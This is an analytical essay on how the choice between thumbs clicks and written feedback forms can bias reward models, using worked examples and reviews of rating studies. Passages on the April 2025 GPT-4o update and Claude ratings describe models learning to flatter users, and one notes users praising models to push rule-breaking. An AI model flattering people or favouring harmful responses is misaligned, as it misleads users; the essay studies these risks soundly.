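The size of the false preference depends on how length and expertise jointly affect use of the form. Suppose novices use it for 10 percent of short responses and 20 percent of detailed ones, while experts use it for 40 and 80 percent. Everything else stays the same.

Detailed responses now double the use of the form in both groups. Experts fill in four times as many forms as novices whatever the length, so their share of the forms is 80 percent for both kinds of response. Approval on the forms is 48 percent for both, so the false preference disappears there, but it remains among the clicks. Novices click on 90 percent of short responses and 80 percent of detailed ones, while experts click on 60 percent and 20 percent. The experts' share of clicks therefore falls from 40 to 20 percent, and approval among the clicks rises from 64 percent for short responses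 to 72 percent for detailed ones.

A simple mechanism would produce these numbers. Suppose a rater fills in the form if the response gives them something to write about and they are willing to spend the time, and otherwise clicks. The two conditions are independent. Every detailed response and half of the short ones meet the first condition, and four fifths of experts and one fifth of novices meet the second. Anyone who completed the form met both conditions, so the length of the response gives no further information about whether they are an expert or a novice. Anyone who clicked failed at least one. If the response was detailed, the rater must have been unwilling to spend the time, and is probably a novice.

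*Causal Inference* describes a medical version. Surgery protects patients from dying of a tumour, and a gene affects their risk of a fatal heart attack. If the two mechanisms are entirely separate, surgery and the gene become related among the patients who died but remain unrelated among the survivors, who must have escaped both causes of death.

Nguyen and colleagues show that in the simple graph, at least one of the two channels must be biased if the response and the trait both affect the choice. The pattern of use determines which channel is biased and in which direction. The table adds a third pattern, in which experts use the form heavily only when the response is detailed.

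| Use of the form by novices (short, detailed) | Use of the form by experts (short, detailed) | Gap on forms | Gap among clicks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10%, 50% | 50%, 90% | 7.6 points | 7.6 points |
| 10%, 20% | 40%, 80% | 0 points | 8.0 points |
| 10%, 20% | 20%, 80% | −5.3 points | 10.8 points |

In the last row, raters seem to dislike detail when they fill in forms and to like it when they click. The pooled gap is zero in all three rows.

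The signs depend on whether the odds ratio's numerator is larger than its denominator. In the last row, the numerator (0.10 × 0.80 = 0.08) is larger than the denominator (0.20 × 0.20 = 0.04), so experts are over-represented on forms about detailed responses and pull approval down. The bias can also have either sign in Berkson's hospital data. In one of his tables, which Nguyen and colleagues reproduce, 3 percent of the general population have an inflamed gallbladder, whether or not they have diabetes. Among hospital patients, the figure is 4.9 percent for diabetics and 3.3 percent for everyone else, so diabetes looks harmful to the gallbladder, whereas it looked protective in the town of 10,000.

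A study of British families shows the same arithmetic in real data. A child's sex is set at conception and should be unrelated to the mother's education. *Relationship between collider bias and interactions on the log-additive scale* tests this with the Avon Longitudinal Study of Parents and Children, which recruited pregnant women in the early 1990s. Among all the families, the log-odds coefficient linking education to the child's sex was −0.018, indistinguishable from zero. Among families whose child returned a questionnaire at age 20, it was 0.116, too large to attribute to chance. In total, 22.0 percent of sons returned the questionnaire, compared with 35.9 percent of daughters, and children of more educated mothers were more likely to return it.

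The researchers then modelled the logarithm of the probability of returning the questionnaire, including an interaction term that is zero when the effects of education and sex multiply, as in the middle row of the table. They estimated the term at 0.133, almost the same as the 0.134 by which the coefficient had shifted. Mothers' depression also predicted who returned the questionnaire, but the researchers found no clear interaction with the child's sex, and the coefficient for depression shifted by only −0.034. A trait can therefore strongly affect participation without causing much bias.

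The engineers would struggle to use an unbiased channel, because finding it requires knowing how often experts and novices use the form for each kind of response. With that information, they could correct for expertise directly. If they don't have it and adjust for the channel across all the data, they get an average of the two channels' gaps. Nguyen and colleagues explain that linear regression weights each channel by its size and by how evenly the feature is split within it. In the middle row, the average is 5.1 points, even though one of the two channels is unbiased.

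### Why strictness cancels in a comparison

Suppose that each rater, instead of judging a single response, now sees a short and a detailed response to the same prompt and picks one. Strictness then cancels out, as a generous rater's extra amount does in the Bradley–Terry formula.

British exam boards have used this to compare their standards. They once asked senior examiners whether a student's work from another board was above, at or below the grade boundary, but the answers depended on where each examiner placed the boundary. Bramley (2007), in *Paired Comparison Methods*, explains that the boards removed the effect of each examiner's severity by asking instead which of two pieces of work was better. Bramley credits the psychometrician David Andrich with the proof that severity cancels, and notes that this happens through the design of the task, before anyone fits a statistical model.

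The same holds for the experts and novices. An approval rate of 40 percent is −0.41 on the log-odds scale and a rate of 80 percent is 1.39, so the groups differ by 1.79. Length does not change either number. An expert gives a detailed response and a short one the same low score, and a novice gives both the same high score, so each picks the detailed response half the time. The detailed response is therefore picked 50 percent of the time in both the forms and the clicks, however unevenly the two groups use them.

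This works only if the same person judges both responses. Engineers sometimes build comparisons from separate ratings by pairing an approved response with a rejected one. If they pair the forms in the original example at random, the detailed response wins 57.6 percent of the pairs that contain one response of each length. With the clicks, it wins 58.9 percent. These comparisons keep the full false preference, because a lenient rater may have judged one response and a strict rater the other.

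In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), a study of expert aesthetic judgement, judges who scored items one at a time had average scores ranging from 2.30 to 3.65 on a five-point scale, and their share of extreme scores (1 or 5) ranged from 10 to 81 percent. Their rankings agreed more closely when they compared items in pairs, but they declared ties at rates ranging from zero to 25.7 percent. Bramley reports a similar problem with the exam boards' old "same standard" category, which some examiners defined much more broadly than others. A tie button therefore reintroduces a rater trait that does not cancel, and dropping the ties before training selects on that trait.

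### Why taste does not cancel

An examiner's severity cancels only if they apply it equally to everything they read. Bramley states that the method also needs examiners to agree to some extent on what makes one piece of work better than another. If experts like detail and novices do not, an expert's liking for detail raises the score of only the detailed response in a pair, so it does not cancel.

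People who use AI chat assistants do disagree in this way. *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) estimates individual users' preferences while holding the judged accuracy of responses fixed. A user with average tastes picks a response with a table over an otherwise identical one 54 percent of the time, but 42 percent of users prefer the version without the table. Forty-six percent dislike emoji. Users disagree much less about length, with only 9 percent preferring shorter responses.

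Written feedback carries information about these tastes. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026), 24 percent of participants asked at least once for a longer or more detailed response, and 7 percent asked for a shorter one. Participants who made more requests for brevity in their other conversations also gave length less weight in their ratings. This suggests that if mainly one group used a feedback form, the comments would lean recognisably towards that group's taste. It doesn't establish that people with one taste write more comments than people with another.

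Suppose experts pick the detailed response 70 percent of the time and novices 30 percent. The two groups are the same size, so the target preference is 50 percent. When a pair contains one response of each length, 60 percent of experts and 20 percent of novices record their choice on the form. The table shows the results for 1,000 such mixed pairs per group.

| Data | Experts | Novices | Detailed response chosen |
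|---|---|---|---|
| All mixed pairs | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 of 2,000 (50.0%) |
| Forms | 600 | 200 | 480 of 800 (60.0%) |
| Clicks | 400 | 800 | 520 of 1,200 (43.3%) |

A model trained on the forms would score detailed responses 0.41 higher on the log-odds scale, and one trained on the clicks would score short responses 0.27 higher. A single model given a channel marker along with the text could learn both preferences, and the engineers would have to decide which marker to use when scoring new responses.

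These errors come from giving real preferences the wrong weight, because experts filled in three quarters of the forms about mixed pairs. In the earlier example, by contrast, no rater's preferences explained the 7.6 points.

*Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) proves that when raters differ in unobserved ways, a Bradley–Terry model ranks responses by their Borda count, the average probability that a response beats the alternatives. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) adds that this rule favours compromise responses that no group strongly dislikes over responses that divide people. Because the probabilities are averaged over raters, any step that changes the share of experts in the data changes them directly, and can make a divisive response appear popular.

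The engineers might try to repair the split by averaging the two channels, weighted by how often raters use each. This works only with the right weights. Suppose that half of all pairs contain two responses of the same length, and that 20 percent of each group use the form for those. The form then accounts for 40 percent of mixed pairs but 30 percent of pairs overall. With the overall figure, the average is

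0.30 × 60.0 + 0.70 × 43.3 = 48.3 percent

This suggests a slight preference for short responses that does not exist in the population. The pairs of matching length provide no information about whether raters like detail, but they have changed the weights. If channel use depended only on the rater, the averaging would recover the target. For example, if 60 percent of experts and 20 percent of novices used the form for every pair, the weights would be 0.40 and 0.60 and the average would be exactly 50 percent. The error therefore arises because the responses affect the choice of channel.

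Some adjustments to comparison data have no effect. If the engineers add a fixed amount to every score from the form, both responses in a pair receive it and it cancels, just as strictness does. The model still learns the pooled preference of 50 percent. To separate the experts' taste from the novices', an adjustment must let the value of detail vary by channel, for example through a channel marker in the text or a separate model for each channel.

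How much this matters depends on how evenly a feature divides people. Suppose that people who like a feature choose the response with it 70 percent of the time and use the form 20 percent of the time, while people who dislike it choose that response 30 percent of the time and use the form 60 percent of the time. *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* found that 9 percent of people prefer less length. With that split, the longer response would be chosen 66.4 percent of the time overall, 60.8 percent in the forms and 68.1 percent in the clicks, so a model trained on either channel would learn roughly the right preference. For tables, the paper found that 42 percent are against them. With that split, the response with a table would be chosen 53.2 percent of the time overall, 59.4 percent in the clicks and 42.6 percent in the forms, so a model trained on the forms would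 learn to avoid tables that most users want.

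## Evidence that channel choice depends on the rater and on the response

The worked example used invented rates for how often experts and novices chose the form or the thumb. Among real users, collider bias can arise only if that choice depends on both the response and some trait, such as strictness, that affects their judgements. Few researchers have set out to test this. Most wanted to know how to collect more feedback or what it is useful for, so the evidence comes from the details of their results.

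### Who clicks and who writes

In May 2023, Cooper and Zafiroglu surveyed 526 ChatGPT users about the feedback they had given. They found that 76.0 percent had clicked a thumb, 62.9 percent had compared a regenerated response with the original, and 29.0 percent had written a comment. Because ChatGPT's text window opened after a click, the survey asked about comments only if the person had clicked, and 38 percent of those people had written one. People also wrote comments less regularly than they clicked. Among those who had clicked, 53.3 percent said they did so at least half the times they used ChatGPT, while 26.4 percent of those who had written comments said they wrote them that often.

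Daily users of ChatGPT were more likely to have clicked a thumb (Cramér's V = 0.17), and people who had used AI or data science tools were more likely to have written comments (0.15). Writing also varied by region (0.19). These associations were fairly weak, as Cramér's V runs from 0 for no association to 1 for a perfect one. If experience with AI tools was as common among clickers as in the whole sample, roughly 47 percent of experienced clickers wrote comments, compared with 32 percent of other clickers. This 15-point gap is much smaller than the 40-point gap between experts and novices in the worked example. Formal training in AI narrowly missed statistical significance as a predictor of writing. Apart from region, demographic groups used the channels in similar proportions.

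Seventy-eight respondents explained why they had given no feedback. Twenty-seven did not know they could, seven did not know how, and 21 lacked the time or interest. These reasons have more to do with the person than with any response. Another 17 were satisfied and felt no need to react, while only one was dissatisfied but doubted that feedback would help. Engineers who counted silence as disapproval would have misclassified the 17 satisfied users.

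The survey is weak evidence about ordinary users. Cooper and Zafiroglu recruited through social media, AI forums and Prolific, a site that pays people to take surveys, where they screened people with questions about chatbot use and feedback. They warn that the sample does not represent ChatGPT users or even those who give feedback. Respondents also described their habits from memory, and logs from another product suggest that clicking is much rarer than respondents reported. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) studied 372 developers who used a coding assistant inside Google over nine weeks. The developers gave a thumbs up or thumbs down on about 200 of some 36,000 turns, or 0.6 percent, and in about 2 percent of conversations.

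A person's device can also determine the channel. In *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI*, Frik, Bernd and colleagues (2026) partnered with the online marketplace eBay to inspect 32 AI products that ask for feedback. Some asked phone users only for negative feedback but asked website users for both positive and negative feedback, and others gave phone users no way to give feedback. This difference exists before anyone reads a response, and it could contribute to collider bias if phone users also judge responses differently, for example because they are in more of a hurry.

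People can also drop out of the data by quitting the product. Nam and colleagues used a language model to score the sentiment of developers' messages, and found that developers who sent more negative messages in one four-week period were slightly less likely to use the assistant in the next. The correlation was only 0.15, and many other things affect whether a developer keeps using a tool. But if unhappy users tend to leave, those who remain to click are, on average, more contented than the group that started.

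### What makes people click

Frik and colleagues also watched 13 eBay users try a prototype feedback tool. They randomly assigned each person one of ten imagined problems, such as a biased, inaccurate or offensive response, and asked how they would tell eBay about it. Participants readily chose the thumbs for unhelpful or irrelevant responses. When the problem seemed harmful or technical, some skipped the thumbs and looked for a reporting option or customer support, or wanted to tell the chatbot directly.

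Because the researchers assigned the problems, differences in who encounters which problem cannot systematically explain this pattern. This is the least confounded evidence here that the response affects the channel, but it is very limited. Thirteen people covered ten scenarios, the problems were imaginary, and Frik and colleagues describe what "some participants" did without giving counts.

All the scenarios involved something going wrong, so the participants chose a channel partly according to the kind of problem. This suggests a direct arrow from the response to the channel, as well as one through satisfaction. The direct arrow is more worrying because it can produce preferences that nobody has. When the prototype showed the thumbs on top of a generated image, some people didn't notice them because the icons blended into the picture. The colours of an image could therefore directly affect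 whether anyone rates it, even if nobody cares about those colours.

*CharacterFlywheel* describes patterns in user feedback from real conversations on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, but doesn't publish rates. Users tended to click thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when the assistant was likely to be thanking them or wishing them good night.

The end of a conversation is a common cause of the pleasantries and the click, so the arrows are

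pleasantries ← end of conversation → click ← strictness → label

Training only on clicked responses opens this path even if pleasantries have no influence on clicking. Comparing responses from the same point in a conversation would close it. Meta's classifiers had a simpler problem. They learned to predict whether a response would get a thumbs-up and counted everything else as 0, so a farewell could score well because people click before they leave. That error would occur even if all raters were identical, so the pattern is evidence about clicking habits, not an observed case of collider bias.

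The project also found that the ratio of positive to negative labels differs between tasks, but this is harder to interpret. Romantic role-play might please people more than image generation does, attract people who rate more generously, or give people different reasons to click. We can't distinguish these explanations from the ratios alone.

Nam and colleagues provide rough evidence that strong feelings lead to clicks, as Metz and colleagues had expected of optional buttons. Their language model classified about 8 percent of all turns as positive or negative, based on the developer's next message. Of the roughly 200 turns with a thumb, 32 were classified this way, which is about 16 percent, or twice the overall rate. However, some developers may be more expressive both in their messages and with the buttons, in which case the doubling would reflect the rater and not the response.

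Other features may have little effect on whether people give feedback. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) examined refusals in two public collections of conversations. From each, they sampled 1,000 turns that drew complaints, 1,000 that drew praise and 1,000 at random. Refusals were about equally common in all three groups, at around 2.5 percent in one collection and under 1 percent in the other. With so few refusals, though, only a large difference would have been noticeable.

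### Mostly positive thumbs, mostly negative text

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed 563,612 conversations that users of Anthropic's assistant Claude had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down. They sampled about 43,000 from each month between October 2024 and October 2025, and a smaller number from November 2025. The share of thumbs-up fell from 75.7 percent in October 2024 to 73.4 percent in November and 72.8 percent in December, but had risen to 83.7 percent by October 2025. It averaged 79.8 percent over the period.

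Sharma and colleagues caution that these users selected themselves and may have been more likely to rate conversations that were notably helpful or notably bad, so they advise against comparing rates in this dataset with rates in ordinary Claude traffic. Without the unrated conversations, we can't tell whether users were more likely to rate conversations they liked or ones they disliked. About four in five ratings were positive. This would happen if users liked 80 percent of conversations and were equally likely to rate those they liked and those they disliked. It would also happen if they liked half of all conversations and were four times as likely to rate those, or if they liked 95 percent and were nearly five times as likely to rate the ones they disliked.

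The rise over the year is ambiguous for the same reason. Claude may have improved, or different people may have started giving feedback. Sharma and colleagues face this problem in explaining why signs of vulnerable users became more common in the rated conversations. One possibility they raise is a change in the responses, since better models make fewer basic mistakes and complaints about those mistakes therefore take up less of the data. Another is a change in the raters, with more vulnerable people giving feedback. The researchers could not separate the two effects.

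People also give feedback by typing remarks such as "thank you" or "revise it" in the conversation. These remarks are much less positive than the thumbs ratings. *WildFeedback* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-4 to look for them in 148,715 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from a chatbot that was free to people who shared their conversations. GPT-4 detected dissatisfaction in 13,582 conversations and satisfaction in 5,447, which is still less negative than the feedback from the developers at Google.

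| Study | Product and users | Channel | Positive to negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharma and colleagues | Claude, general public | Thumbs | 4 to 1 |
| Shi and colleagues | ChatGPT models on a free service, general public | Typed remarks, counted by conversation | 1 to 2.5 |
| Nam and colleagues | Coding assistant, Google developers | Typed remarks, counted by turn | 1 to 7 |

The products, users and periods all differ, and any of these differences could produce a gap, so the comparison doesn't establish that pleased people click and annoyed people type. A comparison within one product would be more informative. Nam and colleagues had feedback from both channels, but they don't report in their main text how many of the roughly 200 thumbs ratings were positive.

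The two kinds of feedback also serve different purposes. Users have to say what is missing if they want a better answer, but they can carry on or leave if they are happy. Liu and colleagues give the example of a user asking the assistant to label the y-axis of a plot, which implies that the first attempt was incomplete. Shi and colleagues also count requests for revision as signs of dissatisfaction. Many people who make such requests might still have clicked thumbs-up on the finished plot.

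Estimates of how often people type feedback depend heavily on the method. GPT-4 found a sign of satisfaction or dissatisfaction in about 12.8 percent of the WildChat conversations. When Liu and colleagues read 34 WildChat conversations, they found feedback in the user's second message in 30 of them, counting rephrasings of the original request as feedback. GPT-4o-mini, a smaller model, found only 36 percent of the messages that contained feedback in all the conversations they had labelled by hand. If a model misses polite complaints more often than open praise, or the reverse, the ratio in the table will be wrong.

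Praise doesn't always mean approval either. Liu and colleagues compared WildChat with a dataset from Chatbot Arena, a site where people test AI models against each other. The prompts that led to praise were of higher quality than average in WildChat but lower in the Chatbot Arena data. Many of those Chatbot Arena prompts came from people who were trying to get the model to break its rules and praised it to encourage it to go further. A reward model trained on that praise would learn to prefer harmful responses.

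### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI trained its flattering GPT-4o update partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users who chose to give them. OpenAI says these ratings are often useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. The update also included changes involving memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

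Offline tests before the launch generally looked good, but none of the tests required for launch measured sycophancy. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. The small number of users who tried the new version in A/B tests seemed to like it, and OpenAI decided to launch because of their positive signals, a decision it has since called "the wrong call". Two days after the rollout finished, OpenAI changed the model's instructions to limit the damage, and it began withdrawing the new version the next day.

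OpenAI's A/B tests measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. The same kind of feedback therefore helped train and evaluate the model, so a bias in who clicks could have affected both training and evaluation.

The episode shows that a reward signal from self-selected users can contribute to harm. It doesn't show that collider bias was responsible, because the clicks would look much the same under several explanations. Users may like flattery, in which case OpenAI would have had the same problem if every user had rated every response. People who enjoy flattery may also click more than people who dislike it, which would make a real preference look stronger than it is.

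Collider bias, by contrast, could arise even if flattery made no difference to whether anyone approves of a response. Suppose strict users click thumbs-up or thumbs-down on every response they read, while lenient users seldom click unless a warm remark prompts them. Flattering responses would then get more of their ratings from lenient users, and so more thumbs-up. A model trained on the clicks would learn to flatter people who don't want it.

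To distinguish these explanations, OpenAI would need ratings from randomly chosen users, including those who normally don't give feedback. Its account contains no such ratings. The side-by-side preferences could also help, because a user's strictness affects both versions equally. If users preferred the new version in those comparisons, strictness alone could not explain its popularity. OpenAI does not say which of its measures were favourable.

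Sharma and colleagues found a similar pattern in the Claude data. Users gave a higher share of thumbs-up than average to conversations that risked leading them to false beliefs, to value judgements that were not their own, or to actions that went against their values. The researchers suggest that users sometimes prefer such conversations in the short term, but did not have the same users' ratings of alternative responses.

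They also tested a standard reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless responses. For each of 360 artificial prompts, they generated 32 responses and checked whether choosing the highest-scoring ones made the risky behaviour more common. Choosing this way had little effect on how often the behaviour appeared, although the thumbs ratings would suggest a clear preference for it. The difference could come from which people choose to click, from the instructions and data used to build the reward model, or from the artificial prompts.

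### Both arrows in the same data

The arrow from the response to the channel has better support, from the small randomised test at eBay and Meta's observations of real conversations. The classifier that Han and colleagues trained to predict hearts from text is also consistent with this arrow, though it could have learned partly from differences between the people who wrote the prompts. These studies don't establish how strongly a particular feature, such as length, affects the choice between a click and a comment.

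A rater's traits plausibly affect which channel they choose, and Cooper and Zafiroglu estimate the size of this effect for a few traits. Most of the evidence comes from a single survey, though. People with experience of AI tools may write more comments, but this causes collider bias only if they also give higher or lower labels than other people. The survey can't show whether they do, because it didn't ask anyone to judge a response.

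Two of the studies suggest that channel choice depends on both the rater and the response. In the survey, some people stayed silent because they did not know about the buttons and others because they were satisfied. In the eBay test, participants were especially likely to skip the thumbs buttons when a problem was serious and they thought the buttons only recorded a vote. Neither study has the labels needed to check whether this dependence distorts a preference.

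Company logs come closer. Nam and colleagues had an average of about 97 turns per developer, including all the turns that nobody rated, so in principle they could compare how the same person reacted to different responses. However, the 372 developers gave only 200 thumbs ratings, about one for every two people, which is far too few to estimate anyone's habits. Sharma and colleagues had more than half a million ratings, but their thumbs data leave out unrated conversations, and they did not follow users across conversations.

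As in the worked example, the size of the bias would also depend on how the response and the rater's trait combine to affect the choice of channel. Typed feedback suggests that they can combine quite strongly. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) describes a user who asks for a pasta recipe and then says that it should be vegan. A vegan has a reason to comment on a recipe with meat but not on a vegan one, while many other people would not comment on either. The recipe's effect on the channel therefore depends on who reads it.

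Typed complaints and corrections may often reflect the particular needs of the person who wrote them. Don-Yehiya and colleagues used a language model to decide whether such comments contained a lesson that should apply to everyone who asked the same question. It judged that 47.9 percent did, and a human reviewer agreed with 86.1 percent of a sample of its decisions. The data cannot show how the response and the person's needs jointly affect whether someone comments, because the researchers extracted only cases in which someone did.

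## Evidence that the channel changes the answer, and the case for adjusting

The engineers have a good reason to want to adjust for the channel. The same person may judge a response more harshly when filling out a form than when clicking a quick thumbs-up or thumbs-down, because having to describe what went wrong prompts them to look for faults. If detailed responses attract more forms, they will then get worse labels than short ones, even if nobody minds detail. Comparing forms only with forms, and clicks only with clicks, removes that penalty.

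In the worked example, this argument would be conclusive if experts and novices were equally easy to please. Suppose both groups approve of 60 percent of responses on the form and 70 percent by click. Clicks supply 70 percent of the ratings for short responses and 30 percent for detailed ones, so overall approval is 67 percent for short responses and 63 percent for detailed ones. Within each channel, short and detailed responses have the same approval rate. Ignoring the channel therefore creates a false 4-point preference for short responses, and adjusting for it gives the correct difference of zero.

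The evidence that strict people prefer certain channels is also weak, so an engineer could reasonably argue that a channel effect is the more likely of the two problems.

The strength of the case for adjusting depends on how much the channel itself changes labels, and the engineers can't learn that by comparing the channels' averages. In the original example, forms were 16 points harsher than clicks even though the channel had no effect on anyone. Comparing separate studies has the same weakness. *Spotting false news and doubting true news*, a meta-analysis of how people judge headlines, found that people were worse at telling true news from false in studies with a yes-or-no question (effect size 0.91) than in studies with a four-point scale (1.28). But each research team chose its own scale, headlines and participants, and the meta-analysts caution that the difference is hard to interpret.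 To isolate a channel effect, someone other than the rater has to assign the channel.

### Experiments that assigned the interface

Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023), in *Annotation Sensitivity*, recruited 917 people in the United States through Prolific and randomly assigned each of them to one of five versions of a labelling task. The versions differed only in how the questions were arranged. Everyone read the same definitions and marked up to 50 tweets for hate speech and offensive language. In each version, three people judged each of the same 3,000 tweets.

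| Arrangement of the questions | Labelled offensive | Labelled hate speech |
|---|---|---|
| Both on one screen, tick all that apply | 51.6% | 26.8% |
| Two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 58.8% | 29.6% |
| Two screens per tweet, offensive language first | 58.5% | 28.2% |
| All tweets for hate speech, then all for offensive language | 54.4% | 33.5% |
| All tweets for offensive language, then all for hate speech | 59.0% | 31.8% |

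Annotators were randomly assigned to versions, so their strictness could not influence the channel. The largest differences, 7.4 points for offensive language and 6.7 for hate speech, are therefore good estimates of the interface's effect. Annotators generally applied a label less often when its question came second. Kern and colleagues suggest that tired annotators may have judged the second batch of tweets less well.

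The differences carried over into classifiers that Kern and colleagues trained on the labels from each version and tested on labels from all five. Classifiers trained on the one-screen labels were the worst at recognising offensive language, with a balanced accuracy of 77.2 percent, compared with 79.2 to 80.2 percent for the others. Kern and colleagues suspect that the one-screen version is also the most common in practice, because it needs the fewest clicks.

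The engineers could not simply borrow one of these figures for their own product, because the effect of moving from one screen to two changed direction between studies. In earlier work by Beck and colleagues, which Kern and colleagues also describe, people labelled 40.0 percent of tweets offensive on a single screen and 34 to 35 percent on two. In the later study, moving to two screens raised the rate by about 7 points.

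Using AI models as raters does not avoid the problem. Reiter, Kern and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable but Design-Sensitive*, gave the same 3,000 tweets to seven language models under 12 task designs. The designs varied the order of the questions, whether tweets came one at a time or in batches of six, and whether the model had to state its confidence. Because a model keeps no memory of earlier runs, the same rater could label the same item under every design, which is hard to do with people. Median agreement was 0.91 when a design was repeated and 0.76 when it was changed, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The share of tweets that received a label had a standard deviation of 5.6 to 5.7 points across designs for the models, compared with 2.7 to 3.3 points across the five versions given to human raters.

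In all these experiments, people judged one item at a time. In a comparison, a general tendency to be kinder when clicking would cancel out, just as strictness does. But the interface can also change which qualities people look for, and that effect does not cancel out.

Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2026), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tested this with a simple game. Players steer a delivery vehicle around a grid, losing a point for each move and gaining points for coins and for reaching the goal. The researchers taught all the participants these rules, then asked them all to compare pairs of short routes. A person can reasonably judge a route by the points it collected or by the quality of the driver's decisions, and the two standards sometimes favour different routes. The researchers randomly assigned what accompanied the comparisons.

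Displaying one of the two measures beside each route moved people's choices towards it, even though nobody told them to use it (about 40 people per group). Training people to apply one of the standards also moved their choices towards it (10 per group). Changing only the wording of the question had a smaller effect. Asking which path had "better immediate outcomes", rather than which path people preferred, shifted choices slightly towards points collected (nine per group). A question about better decision-making produced no statistically significant shift.

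All the groups had learned the same scoring rules, so the changes came from how people applied them. However, the researchers removed people who did poorly on a comprehension and attention test given after the comparisons. If the training affected who passed, the removals could have introduced some of the selection that random assignment is meant to prevent.

### Ratings and comparisons of the same responses

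Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, studied channels closer to those used for reward models. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk judged 500 pairs of responses from Alpaca-7B, an early open chat model. Some scored each response separately from 1 to 7, while others saw both responses and chose one or called them equal. The researchers converted the scores into a win, a loss or a tie and combined three workers' judgements in each channel. The two channels gave different results for 59.4 percent of pairs.

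That number overstates the conflict, because the channels picked opposite winners in only 14.2 percent of pairs. In about 45 percent, one channel produced a tie and the other a winner.

Different people also supplied the two sets of labels. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* describes them as the same annotators, but Bansal and colleagues list 13 workers for ratings and another 13 for comparisons, and do not report assigning them at random. Some of the disagreement may therefore reflect who the workers were. Much of it may also be ordinary inconsistency. When Bansal and colleagues checked a fourth worker's comparisons against the majority of the other three, agreement was 62.7 percent, counting a pair as half an agreement if only one side called it a tie. By the same rule, agreement between the ratings and the comparisons was 63.1 percent, so the two channels agreed about as well as people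 using a single channel did. A channel effect is still possible, because the comparison between channels combined three judgements on each side, which should have averaged out some noise and raised the agreement.

In a further test, Bansal and colleagues collected scores from 1 to 7 for both responses in a pair at once. In 58 percent of 500 pairs, these scores implied a different order than the separate scores did. The scale was the same, so a switch from numbers to choices can't explain the disagreement. The researchers think people attend to different qualities when they see two responses together. But without a second round of separate scores for comparison, it is unclear how much of the disagreement would have appeared anyway.

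They also had a single rater, GPT-3.5-Turbo, both score and compare the responses in 42,000 pairs. Its scores and comparisons disagreed 58 percent of the time, though it reversed its preference outright in only 8.9 percent of pairs. Differences between raters cannot explain this disagreement.

Bansal and colleagues then trained reward models on GPT-3.5-Turbo's labels and used each one to pick the best of 64 responses to new prompts. They measured how often human judges preferred the chosen responses to those of a reference model. When the judges made comparisons, the reward model trained on comparisons raised the win rate by 11.2 points and the one trained on ratings raised it by 5.3. When the judges gave separate ratings, the model trained on comparisons gained 4.3 points and the one trained on ratings gained 5.0. The choice of target channel can therefore affect which reward model seems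 better.

*Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* removes differences between people by having the same 15 specialists in Chinese painting use both channels, so nobody chose a channel. Each specialist scored 50 paintings on five qualities, rested for two days, and then compared 612 pairs of the same paintings on the same qualities. To make the two kinds of label comparable, the researchers worked out which painting each specialist's scores would favour in every pair. All five specialists in a panel agreed on 42.4 percent of pairs when they compared paintings directly, and on 28.7 percent when the researchers inferred their preferences from their scores.

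The specialists all rated the paintings first and compared them second, so any difference between the channels could partly reflect practice. They knew the paintings better by the second round and spent far longer on it, about 108 hours in total compared with 7 for the ratings. The researchers did provide reference paintings for each score level, which should have helped the ratings. The results suggest that people agree more when they compare paintings than when they rate them, but they don't show that either channel systematically favours a particular kind of painting. Such a bias would teach a reward model the wrong preference, whereas noise alone would make preferences look weaker.

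### A channel can change the order

Botelho, Jun and colleagues (2025), in *Scale dichotomization reduces customer racial discrimination and income inequality*, found the more worrying kind of effect when a home-services platform replaced its five-star scale with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Under the old scale, customers were less likely to give five stars to non-White workers than to White workers. Ratings affected pay, and non-White workers earned 91 cents for every dollar that White workers earned. After the change, the researchers no longer found a racial gap in ratings or income.

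*A Simple Way to Reduce Racial Discrimination in Online Ratings* argues that a five-star scale leaves room for small differences that reflect bias. A customer can mean four stars as praise, but it is a low score when most other customers give five. According to Murray, writing for Rice University's business school, 85 percent of customers gave five stars. With a thumbs up or down, customers judge only whether the work was good, and someone with a mild prejudice may still say yes.

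The platform moved all its customers at once and without warning, so they could not choose their scale. This makes the evidence much stronger than a comparison between people who prefer stars and people who prefer thumbs. But it still compares two periods, so anything else that changed at the same time could have contributed. Follow-up online experiments gave similar results. Participants who were reluctant to acknowledge racial inequality tended to rate non-White workers lower on the five-star scale, but this tendency was weaker with thumbs.

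The effect of the scale depended on whom the customer was rating. If one scale had only been more generous by a fixed amount, the gap between workers would have stayed the same. A feedback form could also have an uneven effect, lowering approval of blunt answers more than approval of polite ones. Clicks and forms would then measure different preferences, and the engineers would have to choose which one to target.

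Channel effects can also differ between raters. When Reiter and colleagues presented tweets in batches, three of the seven AI models labelled more of them as hate speech and the other four labelled fewer.

### Why accuracy may not reveal the problem

A label may shift with the interface because the rater has no firm opinion to report. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, asked 50 people to compare 20 pairs of AI responses each and to explain some of their choices in writing. On four occasions, the explanation page presented the response the person had rejected as the one they had chosen. People pointed out the switch only 9 percent of the time. In 21 percent of cases, their explanation drew on the response they had rejected.

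All the participants used the same channel, and Wu recorded their choices before the switch, so the study does not measure a channel effect on labels. It raises doubts about comments that people write after they click, because some of the reasons they give may be reactions to what the page displays rather than reasons for the original choice.

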